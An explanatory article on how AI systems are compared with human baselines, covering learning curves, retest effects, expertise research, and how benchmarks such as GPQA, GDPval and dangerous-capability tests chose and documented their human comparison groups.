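# Human learning curves as a yardstick for AI task competence

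## What does it mean to measure an AI against people?

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on the same tasks as an AI, used to interpret the AI's score. Developers use baselines to describe a system as "human-level" or "superhuman", and safety researchers use them to judge how close a system is to a dangerous ability. A reader can conclude little from a score of 60% on a biology test without knowing whether qualified biologists scored 40% or 90%. But human performance varies greatly with who takes the test, how much practice they have had, how long they get and what resources they may use. The researchers who build the baseline choose all of these conditions.

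Suppose an AI finishes a job in 60 minutes, a person new to the work needs 100, and an experienced worker needs 40, and all three do the job equally well. The AI is faster than the newcomer and slower than the experienced worker. It also beats their average of 70 minutes, so it is "better than the average human", but an employer who already has the experienced worker would gain no speed from it. As the newcomer repeats the job, their time falls from 100 minutes to 40. Once it drops below 60, the AI is no longer faster than this person, even though the AI has not changed.

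Real gaps between people can be much wider. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people fixing a handful of real issues in the code of their own organization, the AI evaluation group METR. Some were the code's maintainers, and others were outside contractors, skilled professionals who had never worked on it. One issue was a plotting script that crashed because a file was missing. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes earned full marks. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long on the four issues with times for both groups, though the size of the gap is uncertain with so few issues. An AI that needed half an hour to fix the script would look slow compared with the maintainer but quick compared with the contractor.

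### Novices, practiced workers and experts

The newcomer in the example is moving along a learning curve, the relation between amount of practice and performance. Machines have learning curves too. A practice effect, in psychology, is a change in performance that comes from having done the same or a similar task before. The glossary of McGraw Hill's textbook *Research Methods in Psychology* lists boredom as well as familiarity as a cause, so a bored participant may do worse on a late repetition than on an early one.

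A baseliner is anyone, of any skill level, whom researchers recruit to attempt the tasks for a human baseline. Some baseliners are novices, people without training in the task's field, though studies define "novice" differently and readers need to check each study's definition. A practiced worker has done this kind of task so often that more repetition brings only small gains. An expert has recognized training and experience in the field but may be new to the specific task. METR's contractors were software experts who lacked context, meaning knowledge of a particular project that is not in the task description, so their 81 minutes does not measure how long a practiced worker needs.

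"Human-level" also differs from "human-like". *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the first for matching or exceeding people's scores and the second for resembling people in errors, doubts and spread of answers. An AI can be human-level at mathematics with methods no person would use. In the same paper, 117 people answered items from nine published benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgment, and agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about recognizing supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A perfect AI score on that task would count as far above human level, but it would mostly show that the AI agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

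### Three claims that need different people

A comparison with humans can support the claim that an AI can replace a worker, that it can help someone do what they could not do before, or that it performs better than any person. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

To judge whether an AI could replace a worker, the right comparison is with that worker, who is usually practiced, has their normal tools and knows the workplace well. In the example, that is the 40-minute person. A slower AI may still be the better choice, since it may be cheaper or may run overnight. Someone also has to check the work. As Kwa and colleagues point out, an AI's fix saves money only if its total cost, including the reviewer's time, is lower than the cost of having a maintainer write the fix. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to score a submission. A review of that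 length would use up most of the saving on an issue that a maintainer can resolve in five minutes, but it is small compared with the contractor's 81 minutes.

The 40-minute and 100-minute figures don't help much in testing the claim that an AI lets someone do what they could not do before. Suppose another person cannot do the job without the AI but finishes it in three hours with it. That is a large difference, and timing skilled workers would not reveal it. Researchers call this uplift, meaning the improvement in a person's performance that access to an AI causes, relative to a stated control condition. To measure it, they give the AI to some people and withhold it from others, preferably at random. The result also depends on the control condition. *Best Practice*, a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes uplift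 as relative to a "status quo" such as an internet search. If the control group had no internet, part of the measured gain would be what a search engine could have supplied.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the policy institute RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, without human participants. The same guidelines state that a well-formed claim should name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, what the comparison group had, and the period of the study.

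Both replacement and uplift matter for capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI consider an AI high-risk if it could do a junior AI researcher's work or help a malicious novice develop a weapon. The standard also treats a human expert baseline as an indicator of whether such uplift is possible. This evidence is indirect, because a model that outscores virologists on a written test probably has useful knowledge to pass on, but the test doesn't show whether a novice could act on it.

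The claim that an AI exceeds all people is the hardest to support, because it concerns the best performers and most samples do not include them. If researchers draw 20 people at random, the chance that at least one is in the population's top 1% is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 people it is about 63%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 300. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for placing AI systems along the distribution of human ability, favors the 99th percentile of a sample over its maximum, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. It adds that even a very representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

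IBM tested its chess and quiz-show systems against champions. Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts those matches with research on language understanding, where "superhuman" has often meant better than a group of crowdworkers. Some recent definitions require more than beating champions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

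### Population, preparation, time and tools

Four choices fix what a human score means.

The choice of human population matters because the same AI result can beat one group and lose to another, as with the 40-minute and 100-minute workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that definitions of artificial general intelligence as better-than-human performance leave "human" unspecified, so their success depends on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". But the choice is often less calculated, since researchers commonly use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students and collaborators, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026).

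Frameworks disagree about which people to compare an AI with. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An earlier scale from the same company, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, ranks systems against "skilled adults": the 50th percentile for "competent", the 90th for "expert" and the 99th for "virtuoso". These standards can be very different. If fewer than one adult in a hundred has a given skill, the person at the 99th percentile of all adults may have no training in it. The difference should be smaller for general faculties such as memory and reasoning, which Burnell and colleagues mostly measure, but their sample would set a very low bar for a test of laboratory technique.

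Preparation matters because people who are new to a task may still be on the steep part of their learning curve. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks. It paid each of them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting, which is an unusually large amount of preparation. It also used the best human attempt on each task as the expert score, which makes the human standard even higher.

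A time limit can cut off people who would have succeeded with longer. In an extreme case, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions about images. When participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, they answered 66.9% correctly. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly. Of 20 AI models given the same test, 13 beat the 80-millisecond score and 6 beat the untimed one. Part of the difference between the human scores came from knowing the question in advance, but viewing time had the larger effect.

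Tools matter because an unaided person may fail at something they would manage easily at their own desk. In the same experiment, the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues could get from their participants on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, was 60.6%, while the published human accuracy is about 99%. The comparison is rough because the two tests differed in several ways. However, the participants could not zoom in, and some of the targets may have been too small to make out on the screen.

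### How well do studies document their human baselines?

The broadest check on current practice is *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), which argues that human baselines need more rigor and transparency. The researchers drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report a baseline. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. *Position* concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably. Its lay summary says most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy", and lists as common faults too few human participants and tasks that in effect differed between humans and AIs. The researchers devised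 the checklist and applied it themselves, but they have released their data, so others can dispute the ratings.

McCaslin and colleagues cite this review for much of their advice. Researchers should decide how many people to recruit using a power calculation, which estimates the sample needed to detect a difference of a given size. They should report the uncertainty in both the human and AI scores, and say so if people took a shortened version of the test to save money. They should consider pay, since poorly motivated participants score lower. They should also choose the time limit deliberately, and when the concern is misuse, it should often resemble the conditions a real attacker would face.

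Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and about 28 more gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation. The original studies may have been well run, but a reader cannot tell. Cowley, Natter and colleagues made the same complaint four years earlier in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022). They mention an image-classification study that claimed to exceed human performance based on a single human annotator. They advise researchers to choose novices, experts or a mixture deliberately, and not to use members of their own team.

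SuperGLUE, a well-known set of ten language tasks, listed a human score for each task beside the scores of AI systems, and by 2023 the best systems were ahead on six of the ten. Declerck and colleagues traced where the human scores came from. For six of the tasks, crowdworkers practiced on 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median took the real test. The "human" answer was the majority vote of five of these workers on each of 100 questions, while the AI systems answered the full set. On another task, the score was a plain average of individuals. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for one task nobody had disclosed it. Some of these choices raise the human score and others lower it, so the ten scores do not describe any one group of people.

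A fuller record of the human baseline is not hard to produce. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological capabilities relevant to biosecurity, required its human participants to have a PhD in a field such as molecular biology or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and two years of programming in Python. It allowed them up to five hours per task, paid $200 for each task finished, and banned AI assistance. It enforced the ban with screenshots and by comparing submissions with AI-written answers. These details let readers judge whether five hours was too short or the ban unrealistic.

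For dangerous capabilities, it also matters whether the human baseline is too low or too high. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people with too little time, poor tools or weak incentives will set an artificially low baseline, which may make the AI look riskier than it is. Using the best attempt by well-prepared specialists as the baseline can lead evaluators to underestimate the risk, because an AI can fall short of it and still be far more capable than the people whom a threshold is meant to keep from getting help.

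## How does human performance change with practice?

People who repeat a task usually get faster at it, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. The newcomer in the earlier example went from 100 minutes to 40, but the example left out how many repetitions that takes. The best-known answer is the power law of practice:

T(N) = A + B·N^(−c)

Here T(N) is the time a person needs on attempt number N. The floor A is the time they would approach with unlimited practice, and B is how much longer than A the first attempt takes. The exponent c sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies the time above the floor by 2^(−c), which is 0.8 if c is about 0.32 and 0.5 if c is 1.

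Suppose the floor is zero, the first attempt takes 100 minutes, and each doubling of attempts cuts the time by 20%. The second attempt takes 80 minutes, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. An AI that always needs 60 minutes is faster than this person on the first four attempts, which take the person a little over five hours in total. The fifth attempt takes just under 60 minutes, and from then on the person is faster.

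A floor of zero is unrealistic because most jobs include steps that practice can't remove, such as waiting for a program to run. The table varies only the floor, keeping the first attempt at 100 minutes and c at about 0.32.

| Floor A (minutes) | Attempt 2 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 8 | First attempt under 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 5th |
| 20 | 84 | 71 | 61 | 9th |
| 40 | 88 | 78 | 71 | 31st |
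| 50 | 90 | 82 | 76 | 149th |
| 60 | 92 | 86 | 80 | never |

On their second attempt, these five people's times are within 12 minutes of each other. But one overtakes the AI on the fifth attempt, another on the 149th, and a third never does.

### Power law or exponential?

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom tested the power law on data from 15 experiments, whose tasks ranged from motor skills and quick memory decisions to problem solving. According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018), the power law fitted better than the main alternative, an exponential curve, in all 15. Psychologists came to treat the power law as a law of behavior and built several theories of learning around it.

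The exponential curve is T(N) = A + B·e^(−rN), where r is the learning rate and B is the excess over the floor at attempt zero. Both curves drop steeply and then flatten, but they differ in the share of the remaining improvement a person makes on each attempt. On an exponential curve this share is constant. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* gives the example of someone who learns 20% of what remains on every trial. On a power curve the share shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

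Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the times of all participants before fitting the curves. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) instead analyzed individual data from 475 people in 24 experiments. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, they found that the exponential curve described learning better than the power law in more than 80% of individual cases, and that averaging had biased the comparison toward the power law.

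Averaging has this effect because people learn at different speeds. For example, suppose two people both start 100 minutes above their floor. One removes half of the remaining excess with every repetition and the other removes a tenth, so both follow exponential curves. Their average excess falls by 30% to 70 minutes after the first repetition, by 24% to 53 minutes after the second, and by only 10% on the tenth. Each person still removes the same fraction of their excess every time, but the fast learner has almost none left. Nearly all the later improvement therefore comes from the slow learner, and the average curve flattens out as a power law would.

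Averages can also mislead when some people stop practicing. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, which uses data from Chinese classrooms, average correctness rose from 65.6% on a student's first practice of a pitch to 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. But only about 12% of the practice records reached thirty repetitions, so part of the late gain may reflect which students kept going. Comparisons between new and experienced workers can have the same problem, because the experienced group excludes people who quit.

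Evans and colleagues reanalyzed 17 of the data sets with a method that penalizes a curve for being too flexible. They also allowed for a slow start, in which a person improves little at first and then faster. Some form of exponential performed best in 15 of the 17 data sets, usually with the slow start, and the standard power law performed best in none. The power law's errors were largest at the two ends of the curve. A comparison with an AI usually needs a time from one of those ends, either a beginner's or a fully practiced person's. For one participant learning a complex sequence of key presses, the power law estimated 15.9 seconds for the typical first attempt and 0.11 seconds after extensive practice. The exponential curve gave a much more believable 6.3 and 1.71 seconds.

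These experiments mostly used tasks that take a few seconds, which people can repeat hundreds of times. Nobody repeats a day-long programming job that often, so it is only an assumption in the worked example that the same kind of curve applies to longer work.

### Slow starts, plateaus and jumps

Individual learning is often less smooth than either formula predicts. Researchers have described plateaus, stretches of practice with little improvement, since the 1890s. Evans and colleagues note that plateaus tend to disappear in experiments that let people rest and teach them the best strategy at the start. Outside the laboratory, people often have to find that strategy themselves. Someone can get as good as one method allows, stay at that level for a long time, and start improving again after finding a better method.

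Practice can improve performance suddenly. In experiments by Timothy Rickard, people checked sums such as F + 9 = O, which is true because O comes nine letters after F. At first they had to count through the alphabet. After enough repetitions they could remember the answer, and their times dropped sharply. Evans and colleagues report such jumps in 71% of the practice records. In about half of all the records, people also sometimes went back to counting after the jump.

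Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found the same irregularity in a larger data set of 25,280 individual learning curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. A chain of several power curves fitted the data significantly better than a single one, even after a correction for the extra complexity. Performance usually dipped briefly at the change from one power curve to the next, then rose above its earlier level. A person tested during such a dip looks worse than they did shortly before, although they are about to improve.

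The working environment can also limit a person's performance. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) studied long practice of a simple assembly task and attributed one slump to a mismatch between the person's skill level and their surroundings. More repetition alone may not end such a slump.

### How much do people gain from retaking a test?

Many comparisons between AI and people use test scores rather than times. Psychologists have measured how scores change when people retake an ability test or take an equivalent version. They report the gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On the usual IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points.

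*Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) combined 68 studies of tests that require people to hold information in mind while working with it. Compared with their first attempt, people scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the second, 0.51 higher on the third and 0.81 higher on the fourth, or about 4, 8 and 12 IQ points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.81 takes an average person to about the 79th percentile of first-time test takers. An AI that matches the average first-time test taker would then rank near the 21st percentile of the same people on their fourth attempt.

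The fourth-test figure is less certain than the others. It comes from 16 groups of participants, compared with 95 for the second test, and a few of those groups were in training studies. Adding up the analysis's estimated gains between consecutive tests gives about 0.67 instead. The leveling-off after the fourth test is also uncertain. The estimated gains after that point were small but positive, and there is too little data to tell whether they were real.

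Other reviews find gains of a similar size that stop slightly earlier. A 2007 meta-analysis by Hausknecht and colleagues put the overall effect of retaking cognitive ability tests at 0.24 standard deviations. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covered 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test. The effect also appears when people have a strong reason to do well the first time. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs, whose scores rose significantly on both the second test and the third. Some of that rise may be due to chance, since people who retake a selection test have often scored below their true ability the first time.

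Speed keeps improving for longer than scores do. Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, found that people were 0.24 standard deviations faster on the second test, 0.37 on the third and 0.50 on the fourth, with no sign of leveling off. Gains were larger on complex tasks than on simple ones, where improvement seemed to stop after the second test. A person whose score has stopped rising may still be getting faster, which matters if a claim about an AI depends on how long people take.

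### What carries over, and what fades

People might do better on a retest because their underlying ability has grown, because they are more familiar with the format and less anxious, or because they have learned tricks and answers that work only on that test. In their working-memory analysis, Scharfen and colleagues consider growth in ability the least likely of these explanations. They cite work in which retest scores reflected general intelligence less, and memory more, than first scores did.

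If that is right, practice on one test should help only partly with another. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of methods for producing test questions automatically, puts the average gain at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake the identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version. When the new questions differ only in surface features, such as the numbers in a problem, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. In the working-memory studies, the gains were 0.32 on the identical test and 0.30 on the alternate version. What people learn seems to carry over better to questions with the same underlying structure than to questions built differently. Someone practiced at one task can therefore be close to a beginner at another in the same field.

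The gains from practice also fade. Anderson (1999) gives a formula for forgetting with the same form as the power law, response time = A + B·T^d, where T is now the time since the person last studied the material and d is the rate of decay. Estimates of how long retest gains last vary widely. In the working-memory analysis, the gain started at 0.32 standard deviations and shrank by about 0.005 for each week between the first and second test, so half would be gone after about 32 weeks if the decline is steady. The analysis of response times found that gains disappeared only after about five years. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* cites one study in which gains lasted up to seven years and another in which they shrank after about three months. A person's total number of past attempts therefore can't place them on the curve by itself, because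 someone who did a job fifty times ten years ago may have lost much of the benefit.

### Long-term expertise

Retest studies cover a handful of repetitions, but people can improve for far longer. In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) trained one person to repeat back strings of random digits. After about 250 hours of practice, the longest string they could repeat had grown from 7 digits to 80. Seven is an ordinary score, so a researcher who tested this person only once, before the training, would have had no reason to predict 80.

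In an influential theory of expertise, K. Anders Ericsson (2006) argued that differences between people depend most on deliberate practice, meaning structured activities designed to improve performance. The traditional view had attributed these differences to experience and innate talent. Ericsson also argued that deliberate practice changes the mental mechanisms that experts rely on. Doing a job for years is different, since most of the working day is not designed to improve performance.

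Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the theory in a 2014 meta-analysis of more than 11,000 people. They measured how much of the variance in performance (the spread between better and worse performers) was associated with accumulated deliberate practice. Macnamara (2016), in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, restates the original results: 26% for games, 21% for music, 18% for sports, 4% for education and less than 1% for professions. The overall figure was about 12%, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014). Measurement error must account for some of the remaining variance, because people remember their practice hours poorly and job performance is hard to score. Macnamara reports that the share associated with practice stayed well below half under a wide range of assumptions about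 those errors.

These percentages measure how much of the difference between people's performance is explained by practice, not how much people improve with it. If ten people each practice for 1,000 hours and all improve enormously, practice explains none of the differences between them, because they all had the same amount. The figure for professions suggests that hours of practice are a poor guide to which professional will perform best, though professionals may still learn from practice. People also need very different amounts of practice to reach the same level. Gobet and Campitelli found in 2007 that chess masters' total deliberate practice ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

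Ericsson (2016) disputed a later, sports-only meta-analysis by the same group. He objected that it left out two studies with very high correlations, 0.87 and 0.92, between coach-led individual training and athletes' level of success. A correlation of 0.87 corresponds to 76% of the variance. He also argued that 9 of the 52 results it did include were not pure measures of practice. The second objection seems stronger because mixing practice with other activities could hide a real relationship.

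The two high correlations are harder to interpret because they come from comparisons between groups of athletes at different levels. Leaving out the athletes in between can make a correlation look larger than it would be across all athletes. Neither objection applies to the figure for professions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as deliberate practice. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) question whether the theory is definite enough to test.

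### What can a single measurement reveal?

Participants usually have some relevant experience before a study begins. Newell and Rosenbloom proposed a version of the power law that allows for this, T(N) = A + B·(N + P)^(−c), where P is the amount of practice a person had before the study. A researcher who times someone once knows T and N but can't determine A, B, c or P, because countless combinations of those four values fit a single time.

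A person's time on their first attempt in a study doesn't show whether they will beat the AI with more practice. Suppose two people each take 80 minutes on that attempt. One has done the job once before and is on the zero-floor curve from the table, so they will beat the 60-minute AI on their fourth attempt in the study. The other has done the job hundreds of times and has a floor of 78 minutes, so they will never beat it.

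A second measurement helps, but it can still leave wide uncertainty about when a person would overtake the AI. Suppose a person takes 100 minutes on the first attempt and 88 on the second. Four curves that fit both times give different predictions. On a power curve with a floor of zero, the person would first beat the AI on the 16th attempt. With a floor of 40 minutes, it would be the 31st, and with a floor of 60, it would never happen. On an exponential curve with a floor of 40 minutes, it would be the 6th.

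A small gain between two attempts is also ambiguous. With a floor of zero and c at 0.32, someone with the equivalent of 20 earlier attempts improves by only 1.5% from their first attempt in the study to their second, while a complete beginner improves by 20%. But a person on a temporary plateau or still in a slow start may also improve very little. Random variation makes these cases harder to tell apart, because times vary most early in practice. Researchers need to know each person's prior experience and observe them over many attempts. The preparation in most AI baseline studies allows for much less than this.

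A single measurement shows what a person could do under the conditions tested. If an AI is slower than people on their first attempt, it is very likely slower than the same people after practice, because practice rarely makes anyone worse for long. But an AI that is faster than people on their first attempt may or may not still be faster on their fifth.

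## Should the comparison be with novices, practiced workers or experts?

Practice explains only part of the difference between people. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Both figures appear in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, which collects published human scores on AI tests. An AI that scored 70% would be well ahead of the student and well behind the medalist.

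### Novices

Testing novices shows which abilities are scarce. An AI that can do a task gives untrained people little if most of them can already do it with a search engine, but if almost none can, it may give them an ability they could not get otherwise. This matters for misuse because AI systems may act as what McCaslin and colleagues call "capability multipliers" for inexperienced people. Any claim about uplift therefore has to start from what novices can do without AI.

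The usual objection to novices is that they set a low and vague bar. An AI that knows more virology than the average adult has not achieved much. The average also depends on who is counted. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* points out that the whole world population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI may reach its average more easily than that of a healthy, educated sample. Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults because many abilities that matter in real life develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling.

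*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* offers another reply, comparing the choice of a reference population to the choice of the meter or the Celsius degree as a unit. The choice matters little as long as researchers place every human group and every AI on the same scale. This addresses the vagueness of the comparison but not its low bar. A novice's score is much more informative when specialists have answered the same questions, because the gap between the groups shows how much the specialists' training helps.

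Using different tests for different groups can produce absurd results. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used benchmark scores to place people and AI systems on one capability scale. When it included every benchmark in its data, average people ranked above specialists. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions, which are easy for humans and were long hard for AI, but had tested specialists on difficult science questions. The lab's main analysis leaves out the common-sense tests, but most of its human groups still have only two to four scores each.

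### One science test, several human scores

GPQA, a well-known test, has been given to both specialists and outsiders. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would give 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

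These outsiders were novices only in a narrow sense, since they held or were pursuing PhDs in other subjects. They knew how to read scientific papers and had time to search for them, yet they still did only a little better than chance. The gap of 31 percentage points is good evidence that the questions require training in the specific field. It doesn't measure how the general public would do, though a score far below 34% would be worse than chance.

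Most published AI results use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had answered incorrectly. The human scores on this subset are difficult to interpret because the same people's answers determined which questions were included. The outsiders scored 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, because the subset contains only questions that most of them had missed.

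Selection has the opposite effect on the specialists' score, raising it. The original experts scored 81.2% on Diamond. (They would have scored 100% if the selection rule had been applied strictly, so it must have allowed some exceptions.) OpenAI later recruited its own PhD-level experts, who had played no part in choosing the questions, and they scored 69.7%.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. Its score of 77.3% fell between the two expert scores, above OpenAI's 69.7% but below 81.2%, so whether a headline about "PhD-level" performance was right depended on which PhDs it referred to. OpenAI's comparison was more defensible because its experts' answers had not shaped the test.

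The expert score also combines results from different people. Each specialist answered questions in their own field, whereas the AI answered all of them, so no single person has shown that they can score 70% or 80% across all three sciences. The AI's scores also varied by field. The o1 model scored 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry, so beating the experts overall did not mean that it had beaten the chemists. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make the model more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

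On this test, the choice of human group no longer changes whether AI comes out ahead. The best AI systems scored 93% to 94% on Diamond in June 2026, according to the benchmark index labindex, which also cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. The size of the AI's lead is easy to get wrong. *All evaluations*, a page from the AI-ranking company Artificial Analysis, describes Diamond using human scores of 65% and 34%, which come from the full test. Comparing 94% with 65% gives a lead of 29 points, but the lead is about 13 points over the original experts' score on the Diamond questions.

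### Practiced workers

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), compared AI systems with people who already do the work, which is the comparison a claim about replacing labor requires. It used 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as legal documents, engineering designs and sales forecasts, and supplied a finished example for each task. The tasks took an average of seven hours each.

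The professionals needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also needed a resume that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks.

Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human's work with the AI's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. On a subset of 220 tasks, the graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested, as better than or equal to the human's 47.6% of the time. This was slightly below parity, because an AI as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so its wins and ties together would exceed 50%. AI systems have improved a great deal since those tests in 2025.

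The grades are uncertain. Graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time. When more experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5.

One objection to this kind of baseline is that such carefully chosen people are not typical workers. Someone promoted into management is probably better than the median person in the occupation, so an AI could do worse than GDPval's professionals and still match many of the people an employer might replace. The objection is fair when the claim is about the whole workforce, but weaker when an employer wants to know whether the AI's work would satisfy an experienced colleague.

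The opposite objection is that an AI may match practiced workers on a set of tasks and still be unable to do their jobs. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab reported that AI had passed its "average human" and "domain expert" levels, a commenter replied that average humans and domain experts were still employable. The lab answered that its claim covered only closed-ended technical benchmark tasks. GDPval's tasks are much closer to real work, but they come with full instructions and leave out proprietary software, conversations with colleagues and most unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

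Practiced workers are still the best comparison here, because their time and standards determine whether the AI saves anything. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals did. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional who tried the AI once, checked the result and redid the task if the work was not good enough would be only 1.12 times as fast as a professional working alone.

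### Experts and champions

When a test covers rare knowledge, the human comparison group needs to have that knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Its human experts answered questions matched to their specialties, since a person who works on one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another. They scored 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam, a recent AI model, scored 52% and tied for third among 13 models.

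Results are similar on a sister test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The median expert scored below 31% on questions matched to their specialty, and Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models. Matching favors the humans, because the AI has to answer questions from every specialty. An expert would probably do worse on the full test, so the AI's lead over any one person is likely larger than these figures suggest.

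Expert baselines can be hard to interpret because "expert" can cover people with very different experience. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, compares models with PhD-level experts, who scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. The best models beat the biology experts by up to 60% in relative terms, which means a score of about 61%. But the experts were "PhD holders or equivalent professionals", and the report's example of an equivalent is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may never have worked in a laboratory, and the questions include laboratory techniques.

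McCaslin and colleagues warn that experts' knowledge may not be relevant enough to the threat. They want developers to state each group's specific fields, education and experience, and to disclose whether people answered only questions in their own specialty. If experts score 38%, for example, readers need these details to judge whether the test was hard or the experts lacked the relevant expertise.

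Champions set a much higher standard than ordinary competitors. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of o1 for programming contests. It outperformed 93% of competitors on Codeforces, a site that hosts such contests, but ranked only in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best school-age programmers. The two contests used different problems, but much of the gap must come from the stronger opposition.

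Champions are few, so recruiting them for a study can be impractical. Competition results partly solve this problem because they already identify the best people and show how they performed under known rules. The more serious objection to comparing AI with champions, raised earlier, is that an AI can lose to them and still be more capable than the people who might misuse it.

### What do years of experience measure?

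AISI rates the difficulty of its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need. Its 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the AI must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, have four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks correspond to less than a year of experience and expert tasks to more than ten years. In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them.

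AISI defines these levels by the skill and experience that a task would require, not by comparing the scores of people with one year of experience and people with ten, so they are not human baselines, though they are easy to mistake for them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on over a third of the tasks and that the rest rely on expert estimates. It also notes that other experts could be faster or slower. Timing a veteran on a task doesn't show that someone with three years of experience would fail it.

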